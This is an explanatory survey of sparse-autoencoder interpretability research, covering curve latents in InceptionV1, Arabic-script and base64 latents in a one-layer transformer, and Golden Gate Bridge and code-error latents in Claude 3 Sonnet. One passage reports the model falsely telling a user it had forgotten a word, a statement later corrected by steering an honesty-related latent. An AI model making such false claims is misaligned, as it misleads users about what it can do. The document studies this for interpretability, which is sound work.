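The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The network under study stays unchanged.

The three directions from the earlier example can serve as a small dictionary. Suppose that b = (1, 1), that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and that b_enc is zero. If the two neurons have activations (0, 2.73), the autoencoder works as follows:

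1. It subtracts b, which leaves (−1, 1.73).
2. It takes the dot product with each direction, which gives −1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C.
3. It applies ReLU, which leaves strengths of 0, 2 and 0.
4. It rebuilds the vector as (1, 1) + 2 × (−0.5, 0.866) = (0, 2.73).

The reconstruction is exact, and the autoencoder has described the activity of two neurons as a single feature at strength 2.

The penalty explains why training should find direction B. A dictionary containing the directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) could also rebuild this vector, but the strengths would be 1 and 1.73, which add up to 2.73 and give a higher penalty. When all directions have length 1, the strengths add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild, and they equal it only if the active latents all point along that vector. Training therefore favours directions that match vectors the network often produces. Without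 some limit on length, training could lower the penalty just by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction or by including it in the penalty.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strengths of features. In the example, suppose that λ is 0.2 and the autoencoder gives B a strength of f. The loss is (2 − f)² + 0.2f, which is lowest at f = 1.9. This is below the true strength of 2 because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error.

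Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a top-k autoencoder, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Since k limits the number of active latents directly, the loss only has to include the reconstruction error. In the example, setting k = 1 gives exactly 2 for B. They found that it rebuilt activation vectors more accurately than the standard version with the same number of active latents. Its drawback is that every input gets the same number of active latents, whether it shows a patch of plain sky or a crowded street.

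Neither version solves the problem of features that occur together. If A and B are both active at strength 1, the encoder in the example gives 0.5 for each. Training could change the encoder's weights and constants, but with these three directions no setting gives the right strengths both for each feature alone and for every pair. The problem is smaller in a large layer, where directions can be closer to perpendicular.

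Large autoencoders also tend to accumulate dead latents, which stop activating during training. A latent that never activates doesn't affect the reconstruction, so gradient descent has no information about how to improve it. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. In some of their tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. To reduce this, they started the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and added a second loss that trained dead latents to account for the remaining reconstruction error. In their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, only 7% were dead.

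An accurate reconstruction does not guarantee useful latents. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation vector by giving each one its own latent. Gao and colleagues point out that such a set of latents would have no interesting structure. Researchers therefore have to examine what each latent responds to, as they do with neurons. They disagree about how closely latents match the features a network uses.

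### Curves that no neuron detects

InceptionV1 is a good model for testing sparse autoencoders because researchers already know much about its neurons. Gorton trained them on the five early layers whose neurons Olah and colleagues had sorted into families. She recorded activation vectors at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph and trained each autoencoder on 5 billion vectors. Each autoencoder had more latents than its layer had neurons, from twice as many in the first layer to eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b.

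To save computing time, Gorton sampled positions with strong activations more often, since most positions in a photograph, such as those in the background, produce weak ones. For mixed3b, she also trained these autoencoders only on the wide-window branch, which contains all the curve neurons, because she reasoned that each feature would probably be confined to the branch that suited it best.

She tested the curve latents with the same kind of drawings that Cammarata and colleagues had used for the ten curve neurons, varying the orientation and radius. Some latents closely matched the known neurons. Others responded most strongly to curves at orientations between the ones those neurons prefer, filling several gaps in the family.

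The autoencoder computes each latent's strength from a weighted combination of existing neurons, so the layer's activations must already have distinguished these curve orientations. We can't tell from the new latents how many separate curve detectors InceptionV1 has, because the latents could be fragments of the continuous curve structure that Fel and colleagues propose.

The drawings, photographs from ten levels of activation, and optimized images show what activates the latents. This evidence does not include the weights that connect the latents to later layers, so the case that InceptionV1 uses these intermediate curves is weaker than the case for the original ten neurons, whose connections to circle detectors researchers have traced.

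Gorton also looked at double-curve neurons, which seem likely examples of superposition, although they could instead detect a real shape made of two curves. Of the three latents most strongly connected to neuron 359 in mixed3b, two each responded to one of the curves, and the third still responded to both.

She suspected that the double-curve latent was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum strength of the double-curve latent fell, while the maximum strengths of the two single-curve latents rose. A higher penalty normally reduces strengths, so the penalty alone is unlikely to explain the increase. If the two curves usually appeared together, a higher penalty should have made the autoencoder rely more on the double-curve latent, because using one latent incurs a smaller penalty than using two. The result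 therefore supports the view that the neuron combines two separate features, although the double-curve latent did not disappear and the comparison involves only three autoencoders.

Gorton presents these cases as examples of what she believes is a general trend. She did not survey the latents systematically, so the results don't show what proportion of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons would separate as cleanly. Bozoukov, who applied top-k autoencoders to later layers, suggests using automated methods to describe the network's latents on a larger scale.

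## Features for words, scripts and topics in a small language model

To study a neuron or latent in a language model, researchers start with passages of text that activate it at different strengths, because they can't rely on optimized pictures. They then calculate which next tokens it makes more likely, which lets them read its direct effect as a list of words. InceptionV1's curve neurons have no close equivalent, because they influence the final label only through many later layers. Researchers also ablate the neuron or latent (remove it while the model reads a passage) to see which predictions get worse.

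### Single neurons for sentiment and language

Researchers found some early features without a sparse autoencoder. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used every unit. The researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing the unit's value, though the negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences.

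Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven transformers for neurons that predict a labelled property of the text. They found neurons for French, and one that responds to "return" only in code written in Go. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The French neuron also responds to French names in text written in other languages, so "French text" only roughly describes what it detects.

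Other neurons were much harder to describe. In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of one neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", but it also fired for "prime factors" and many unrelated phrases. No single neuron cleanly identified the phrase "social security", but adding the activations of three polysemantic neurons separated it almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such combinations.

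### A transformer with one layer

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to about the simplest transformer that has an MLP. It has one attention layer, one MLP with 512 neurons, and a residual stream with 128 numbers per token. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text and code. They recorded the MLP's activation vectors and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of them, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 latents. They set aside the 168 latents that never activated in a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 that activated less than once per million tokens.

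A model with one layer makes the effect of a latent easy to calculate. If d is the latent's direction, its effect on the token scores is approximately

d × (output weights of the MLP) × (weights that turn the stream into token scores)

The result is the latent's logit weights, one number for each token in the vocabulary. Only a normalization step comes after the MLP, so doubling the latent's strength roughly doubles its effect on every score. The autoencoder never receives this information, so if a latent that fires on Hebrew also makes Hebrew characters more likely, the match is independent evidence that the model uses that latent.

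The small model's simplicity also makes it less certain that the results apply to larger models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a parallel study of deeper models, also found monosemantic latents with predictable effects on the output.

### The Arabic-script feature

Latent 3450 responds to text in Arabic script, including Persian and Urdu. To test this on millions of tokens, Bricken and colleagues needed a way to recognise Arabic script without consulting the model. Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so a short program can find them. The researchers turned this into a score for a string of text s, which they call a proxy:

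log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

By Bayes' rule, this equals

log [P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script)]

In practice, the proxy for Arabic script is close to a yes-or-no label. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a string made only of Arabic characters scores log(1/0.0013), or about 6.6. If the string contains any other character, the researchers set the numerator to 10⁻¹⁰, which gives a score of about −16.

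Of the tokens that activate latent 3450, 81% are in Arabic script. The share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its strength is above 5. Even 25% is almost 200 times the share in the training data, but Arabic script still doesn't explain most of the weakest activations. The researchers also weighted each activation by its strength, as with curve neuron 379, and found that most of the latent's weighted output comes from Arabic script.

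Latent 3450 is less sensitive than it is specific. In a random sample of text it missed five instances of "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and in each case a different latent for Arabic script fired. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The latent usually fires only on the second, while another latent fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and the proxy was 0.74.

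The latent's logit weights form a large cluster around zero and a small, separate cluster at much higher values. The weights in the small cluster are for Arabic characters and pieces of them. In one short passage where the latent was active throughout, ablating it made the model worse at predicting every Arabic token but better at predicting the full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts. The researchers also steered the model by holding the latent at its highest observed strength while the model continued a list of numbers. In such experiments, the model's text matched their interpretation of the latent.

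Someone studying only the 512 neurons would almost certainly have missed this feature. Among the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, the researchers found only one in Arabic script. The latent's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Different languages are sensible features to combine in superposition because a passage is rarely in two languages at once.

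### DNA, Hebrew and base64

The researchers checked three more latents in the same way. One responds to DNA sequences, written as long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. Another responds to Hebrew, and the third to base64, which encodes any data, such as an image, in 64 ordinary characters. Each latent makes the kind of token it responds to more likely, and none has a matching neuron.

| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Main reasons for disagreement |
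|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other latents cover "al-" and the first halves of split characters |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | Another latent covers the first halves of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts other codes, such as hexadecimal numbers |

When the DNA latent and its proxy disagreed, the latent was nearly always right. In the string 5'-TCT, for example, the latent fires on the punctuation before the first base, where knowing that DNA comes next is useful. A low correlation between a latent and its proxy can therefore reflect a poor proxy as well as a poor latent.

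Bricken and colleagues say they picked these four latents because they are easy to test. Another of their latents seems to track text about fantasy games, but no simple program can recognise such text.

### Tokens, contexts, topics and predictions

Some latents respond to a single token. One in the smallest dictionary fires whenever a word starts with "P" as a separate token, whatever the text is about.

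Token-in-context latents are far more common than the researchers expected. One responds to "the" in mathematical prose, and a larger dictionary has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different settings.

Topical features stay active through a stretch of text in one script, genre or subject. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* lists features for DNA, Hebrew, legal language, web requests and nutrition statements.

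Other latents are easiest to describe by the output they prepare, such as one that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19".

These groups overlap because every latent in a one-layer model directly affects the prediction of the next token. The latent for "the" in mathematical text makes nouns such as "denominator" and adjectives such as "latter" more likely to come next. It also fires on "special" and "this", which often come before the same kinds of words. It is therefore more accurate to describe the latent as predicting a mathematical noun phrase than as representing "the".

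Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, checked which of the 4,096 latents fire on the word "growing" in the *Moby Dick* sentence that begins "Whenever I find myself growing grim". Only four were noticeably active, and they included several kinds of feature.

| What the latent responds to | Strength, as % of its maximum | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of the word "grow" | 45 | Token |
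| Words likely to lead to "me", "myself" or "I" | 15 | Coming output |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12 | Token |
| Verbs for what bodies do, as in "his knees flexed" | 8 | Token in context |

The model reads from left to right, so the mouth mentioned later in the sentence can't explain the bodily latent, which must be responding to something earlier or firing by accident. Grindrod chose "growing" because it is unusually clean. Most words activate more latents, some of them hard to interpret.

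None of the four features tracks a topic. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary autoencoders favour features of single tokens because they treat every token separately. Their example is the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." A latent for plural nouns should fire only at "plants", while one for plant biology should stay active throughout. They reserved a fifth of the latents for features of the second kind and added a loss term that encourages those latents to stay similar from one token to the next.

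The reserved latents then changed smoothly where a text passed from Newton's *Principia* to a genetics question to the Bhagavad Gita. This smoothness proves little, since the loss rewards it. The latents also grouped separate exam questions by subject, which is more informative because the autoencoder had no subject labels. The topical information was already in the activation vectors, and ordinary autoencoders had mostly expressed it through other latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that a latent's past activations help explain the activation vectors of later tokens.

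### Why topics help to predict the next token

If word order is ignored, the probability of the next word is

P(word | text so far) = Σ P(word | topic) × P(topic | text so far)

where the sum runs over all topics. Suppose that a document is about either biology or law, and that "cell" makes up 1% of the words in biology and 0.01% in law. A model that can't tell the two apart should give "cell" a probability of about 0.5%. If the text so far makes biology 99% likely, the probability rises to 0.99%, and if it makes law 99% likely, the probability falls to 0.02%. A feature for the topic therefore improves the prediction at nearly every word. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, use this kind of reasoning to argue that training on next tokens should lead models to infer topics, and they recovered the topics of both artificial and natural documents from models' internal activations.

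In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) traced how a 70-million-parameter model uses a neuron in its fourth layer that responds to German. The neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens. It also enables neurons in later layers to complete common German sequences; these later neurons fire only if the German neuron is active. Replacing the German neuron's activation with its average on English text increased the model's error on German by more than 10%. The error more than doubled on a set of three-token sequences, though the researchers had chosen those sequences because they depended on the neuron.

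The researchers guess that the later neurons may need this signal to avoid firing on similar strings in other languages, in which case it would protect against the interference that superposition causes. The model had learned to predict the sequences before it began to rely on the German neuron for them, and relying on it did not improve the predictions further.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that the one-layer model would require a separate latent for "the" in physics because simply adding the effects of a "the" feature and a physics feature on the token scores would make its predictions too imprecise. Suppose "the" raises the score of "gauge" by 1 and a physics context raises it by 2. Together they raise it by 3, but if "the gauge" is so common in physics that the score should rise by 5, accurate prediction requires something that responds to the combination.

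The combination could also be an artifact of the autoencoder. If the model stores "the" and physics as two perpendicular directions and both are active at strength 1, two latents incur a sparsity penalty proportional to 2. A single latent pointing between them incurs only √2, or about 1.4. The researchers think the model does represent some combinations, but the words these latents make more likely aren't enough to confirm it. A latent for "the" in machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, but so would the sum of a latent for nouns and a latent for machine learning.

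### How latents split in larger dictionaries

The dictionary with 512 latents has one latent for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the dictionary with 4,096 latents, three latents together cover the same strings, and the dictionary with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Two of the three latents were easy to explain. One fires mainly on letters and the other on digits, and they favour nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent makes further digits much less likely. This is because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into a single token, so the token after a single digit can't begin with another digit.

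The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. When they decoded its strongest examples, they found ordinary text, unlike in the strongest examples for the other two latents. Nobody had thought to look for a distinction between encoded text and other encoded data, so this latent is hard to attribute to the researchers' expectations.

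The latent for "the" in mathematical text splits in a similar way. In a larger dictionary, one version favours "quotient" and "subgroup", as in abstract algebra, and another favours "gauge" and "spacetime", as in physics. The splits don't always form a tree, because a latent in a larger dictionary can also combine parts of several latents from a smaller one.

Latents that split from the same latent tend to have similar directions, whereas directions in the simplest toy models of superposition spread out. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the directions stay close because the latents do similar jobs. For example, confusing a digit in base64 with a letter does little harm when both lead to almost the same prediction. If so, a small dictionary summarizes the features coarsely and a large one gives more detail, but this makes it harder to say which size, if any, shows the basic units.

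### Latents that trigger one another

When the model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so one latent can activate another by making a particular token likely. Bricken and colleagues compare the result to a finite-state machine, a system that moves between a fixed set of states by simple rules. In the simplest case, which has one state, the base64 latent makes tokens such as "Qg" and "zA" more likely, and these are plausible base64, so they activate it again.

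In code, two latents alternate on names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. One fires on the capitalised words and makes an underscore more likely to come next, while the other fires on the underscores and makes another capitalised word more likely. Two latents alternate in a similar way on Tamil text, where the model splits most characters into two tokens. One latent is for the first half of a character and the other is for the second. Four latents together produce simple web-page code. In a large dictionary, a longer chain of latents reproduces the phrase "fitness for a particular purpose", which the model would have seen in many software licences.

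The latents in these chains connect through the text the model generates, whereas the parts of InceptionV1's circuits connect through weights. During training, the next token always came from a real document, so the model was never trained on these loops. They arise because each latent separately learned what tends to follow in the data.

### Comparing latents with neurons

Researchers picked out most of these examples, so the examples don't show how interpretable a typical latent is. To find out, Adam Jermyn, one of the *Towards Monosemanticity* researchers, rated a random selection of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each on a scale up to 14, based on how confident and specific his explanation was and how well it fitted both the activating text and the favoured tokens. He scored several levels of activation separately for each one, for a total of 412 levels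 from 162 latents and neurons.

The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means the rater usually couldn't form even a guess about a neuron. The gap is too large for the small sample to explain, but it rests on one person's judgement. The explanations fitted strong activations better than weak ones, so some of these latents may be slightly misaligned with the features they represent.

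The researchers then had Anthropic's language model Claude write an explanation of each latent and use it to predict the latent's activations on new text. Claude's predictions scored much higher for latents than for neurons. But when the researchers repeated the whole procedure on a copy of the one-layer model with its weights randomly shuffled, the median score was higher still. Many latents from the shuffled model respond to a single token, which makes them trivial to explain. A latent can therefore be easy to interpret because of patterns in the text, even if the model has learned nothing.

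Claude used its explanations to predict which tokens each latent or neuron would make more likely, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The median accuracy was 74% for latents, 53% for neurons and 50% for latents from the shuffled model. This comparison is stronger evidence that the latents reflect what the trained model does.

When the researchers replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction from 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. They warn that these percentages probably overstate how well the method works, since a model trained from scratch with a much smaller MLP can reach similar ones.

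Neurons compare better in larger models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. They found that latents that closely match a single neuron account for about half or more of all activations in the later layers of several models. By contrast, when Neel Nanda replicated the Anthropic work on another one-layer model, he found that only 4% of latents were well explained by one neuron.

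Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how consistent each unit's activating texts are. Neurons did about as well as latents when the test used only each unit's strongest activations, but clearly worse over the whole range, which agrees with Jermyn's ratings. The difference was greatest for specific word pairs. The text that most strongly activated the best-matching latent contained the pair for 75.6% of the 1,500 pairs they tried, compared with close to zero for neurons.

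## Abstract features in large language models

Most latents in the one-layer model track a script, a token or an upcoming word, as one would expect from so small a model. In 2023 nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model in public use. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March 2024. They found latents for places, people, programming errors and inner conflict. Many respond to the same idea in several languages, and some to the same idea in pictures.

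### Three dictionaries for one layer

Using only text, the researchers trained three autoencoders on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The stream is narrower than the MLP layers, so training on it takes less compute. Because every earlier layer adds to the stream, a feature that several layers compute jointly should appear there whole.

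| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Some of the "dead" latents in the largest dictionary may just respond to something very rare.

In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. These figures don't show whether the unexplained variance, which could be up to 35%, is noise or features that no latent captures.

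Templeton and colleagues also checked whether they could have found the same features by looking at individual neurons. They compared a random subset of latents from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it accounted for at most 9% of the variation in the latent's strength.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

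The best-known latent, number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones occur on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

No short program can recognise every reference to the bridge, so the researchers could not use proxies like those for Arabic script and DNA. Instead, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 passages that activated the latent. A score of 0 meant the passage had nothing to do with the bridge, and 3 meant the latent had cleanly picked out a reference to it. Passages with strong activations scored high, and scores fell as activations weakened.

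That measures specificity. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the bridge, including texts that don't activate the latent. As a basic check, the researchers used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, after removing any English in parentheses. In each language, this latent had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary.

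The bridge latent also responds to pictures. Some latents are active on almost any image, so the researchers excluded those that responded to a photograph of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the remaining latents, the bridge latent was the most active on a picture of the bridge. The test images were hand-picked, but this is some of the best evidence that the feature belongs to the model. The autoencoder had never received an activation vector from an image, so it couldn't have learned to connect the picture with the words. Claude 3 Sonnet must already have been using a similar direction for both.

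The model uses several latents to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the next most active latents respond to the word "bridge" in many languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks.

To steer the model, the researchers split each activation vector into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They changed one latent's strength in the reconstruction and left the error alone. If the latent has direction d and strength f, and they set its strength to c, the new activation vector is

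x′ = x + (c − f)d

They did this at every token. In a conversation that has nothing to do with the bridge, f is zero, so the change adds the same vector, cd, to each one. Setting c to ten times the latent's normal maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge.

The researchers had named the latent from texts that activate it, then steered the model in conversations where it was inactive, so the experiment could have shown the name to be wrong. They usually had to set a latent beyond its normal range to get an interesting effect, and the model tended to repeat one token endlessly at around a hundred times the latent's maximum. They suspect that large values are necessary because a latent normally activates together with several related ones, whereas steering changes only one.

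A simpler way to get a steering direction is to take the average activation vector on a few texts that contain a concept and subtract the average on a few that don't. The researchers tried this for seven concepts. It worked about as well as the latent for two and gave no useful steering for the other five. The comparison favours latents, because the researchers had chosen concepts for which steering with a latent already worked. They note that the simpler method might match latents with more examples.

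### Errors in code

Mistakes in computer code are a better test of abstraction than bridges, which are concrete objects with a small set of names. Latent 1,013,764 in the smallest dictionary responds to such mistakes. The researchers first noticed it in a short Python function meant to add two numbers, "left" and "right", but which misspelled the second as "rihgt". The latent was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards.

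The researchers then tried to rule out narrower explanations. The latent also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in walking directions written in English, so it isn't a general detector of typing errors. It did fire on division by zero and on a function that received an invalid number, neither of which involves a misspelling. Programs that write past the end of an array or assert that 1 equals 2 also activate it. The researchers don't claim that it covers every kind of error, and they suspect that other latents respond to other kinds.

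Steering worked in both directions. When the researchers set the latent to three times its maximum while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on the misspelled code, the model answered 3, which the function would have returned for 1 and 2 without the mistake. After a small change to the prompt, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, although this result depended on the prompt's exact wording.

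These effects are more informative than the model's claim to be a bridge, because they can be checked against a right answer. If the direction only made the model talk about bugs, that wouldn't explain why suppressing it yields the correct sum. The strengths are still unnatural, though. An autoencoder with a ReLU never gives a latent a negative strength, so setting one to minus five times its maximum pushes the activation vector somewhere ordinary text wouldn't push it through this latent alone.

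Another latent in the same dictionary responds to functions that add. It fires on the name "bar" if an earlier line defined "bar" as a function that adds, but not if that line made it multiply. It also fires if "bar" merely calls another function that adds. The name is the same in each case, so the latent must depend on the definition. With the latent set to five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

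### Inner conflict

Latent 284,095 in the smallest dictionary responds to text about dilemmas and mixed feelings, such as a passage about a man in "a terrible quandary". The response does not depend on any particular word or subject.

Templeton and colleagues found the inner-conflict latent while studying a false statement by the model. They asked the model to forget a word they had given it. The model replied that it had, although a transformer can't forget a word that remains in the text it reads. The latent was active just before that reply. When the researchers set it to twice its maximum at that point, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. A latent for openness and honesty had a similar effect.

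The honesty latent had the effect one would expect from its name. The inner-conflict latent's effect would have been hard to predict from its name, since a person in a dilemma may lie as easily as tell the truth. The experiment shows that the latent's direction affects this answer, but it gives little support to the description "inner conflict", which rests mainly on the texts that activate the latent.

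The researchers similarly distinguish a latent's activity from its function when they discuss questions about the model itself. Questions such as "What is it like to be you?" activated latents for robots, ghosts, confinement, and AI that escapes human control. The researchers point out that a model might use a latent for emotions to produce a statement that it has none, or one for harmful AI to produce a statement that its developers trained it to be harmless. The activations therefore don't show that the model has dangerous goals or feels trapped.

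### Neighbouring directions have related meanings

The researchers measured how close two latents are by the cosine of the angle between their directions. Latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent respond to other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and latents for tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still.

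The pattern also holds for less concrete subjects. Around a latent for immunology, one group of latents concerns people with weakened immune systems, another concerns particular diseases, and another concerns vaccines and laboratory techniques. Another group responds to immunity in the legal or social sense. Around the inner-conflict latent, the groups are less distinct, but latents for trade-offs and conflicting principles lie in one region and those for guilt and reluctance in another.

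The autoencoder received no information about which concepts are related, so the arrangement must come from the activation vectors. However, the researchers chose these neighbourhoods and described the regions themselves, and a reader who knows the labels can easily find a theme in almost any group of latents. The geographical example is the most convincing because readers can check it against a map.

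Larger dictionaries divide the same regions more finely, as they did in the one-layer model. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also add new latents. Near the San Francisco latents, the two larger dictionaries have a group for earthquakes that has no counterpart in the same part of the smallest dictionary.

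### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To see what determines whether a concept gets its own latent, they took 100 to 200 words in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. For each word, they recorded the five most active latents and had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each responds to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept.

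Frequency in the training text was the main factor. Common elements nearly always had a latent and rare ones did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a latent was similar in all four categories, and in each dictionary it was slightly below

1 / (number of live latents)

The largest dictionary has about 12 million live latents, so a concept needs to appear roughly once in every 12 million tokens to have an even chance of being represented by a latent. A dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have the same chance of representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

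Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible connection with Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection appears about 1/n as often as the most common one. If concepts follow this law and an autoencoder learns the most common ones first, a dictionary ten times as large will reach concepts ten times as rare. This calculation treats each concept as a single direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examine how the relationship between dictionary size and reconstruction changes when some concepts need several dimensions.

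The rule describes the autoencoders' dictionaries more than the model. The model and the autoencoders were trained on very similar text, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a concept lacked a latent because it was rare in the model's training text or because it was rare in the autoencoders'. A combination of latents can also carry the information when a concept has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

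The researchers think it quite likely that their largest dictionary contains orders of magnitude fewer features than the model has. They estimate that finding all of them, in every layer, with these methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. A complete inventory was therefore not feasible with these methods, even if the idea of one makes sense.

### Names come from the strongest activations

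The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" fits what the latent does at full strength, but most of its activations are much weaker. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post that welcomes the research overall, warns that such names give a false sense of security. Based on Anthropic's own ratings, it argues that most of the time this latent is active, the text is irrelevant to the bridge. If this is right, anyone who infers from the latent being active on a token that the model is representing the bridge will usually be wrong.

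Templeton and colleagues had noted the loss of specificity and considered several causes. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, or it may be highest for central examples and lower for related ones. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly. Overlap between directions may produce false readings, as it does in toy models of superposition. The name may also be slightly wrong, an error that shows only at low strengths. For example, the researchers called one latent "transit infrastructure" because it responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, but it also responds weakly to instructions about which holes to put machine parts through, so "ways through" might be a better name.

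Researchers can safely ignore weak activations if they are false readings. But if they are part of the feature, a name that leaves them out misdescribes what later layers receive.

The researchers mainly reply that the largest activations affect the model most. Cammarata and colleagues weighted the activations of curve neuron 379 by their strength for the same reason. The researchers also report that rounding weak activations down to zero can make latents more specific without increasing reconstruction error much. But up to about 300 latents are active on a typical token, so many small contributions could still add up, and a small reconstruction error could still have a large effect on the model's behaviour.

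Top-k autoencoders remove many weak activations automatically. Gao and colleagues found that this made latents more consistent, but a large share of randomly chosen activations in their GPT-4 dictionary still didn't fit a single meaning. They also describe names that are too broad, unlike the Golden Gate name, which is too narrow for what activates its latent. For example, one latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" scores well on a common automated test because it covers every case where the latent fires, although it also covers many where it doesn't.

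The problem is older than sparse autoencoders. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports a version of it in BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers saw a simple, clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, but when they used another dataset, the same neuron seemed to represent something else. According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, the neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so its most extreme sentences along a given direction can share a theme that doesn't hold in other datasets. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends testing on several datasets.

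In BERT, the apparent meaning of even the strongest activations changed with the dataset. The bridge latent passes a demanding test for this problem, since its meaning stayed the same across English text, other languages and photographs. The blog post found a different problem, in weak activations on ordinary text, which this test doesn't address.

How strongly a latent activates is also a poor guide to how much it matters for a particular answer. Templeton and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer is Sacramento, because Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, in California. They removed each active latent in turn and measured how far the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" fell. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers,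 but the Lakers latent was the 70th most active in the sentence and the California latent was the 97th.

Removing latents one at a time is slow, so the researchers also estimated the effects with a form of attribution:

attribution = f × (g · d)

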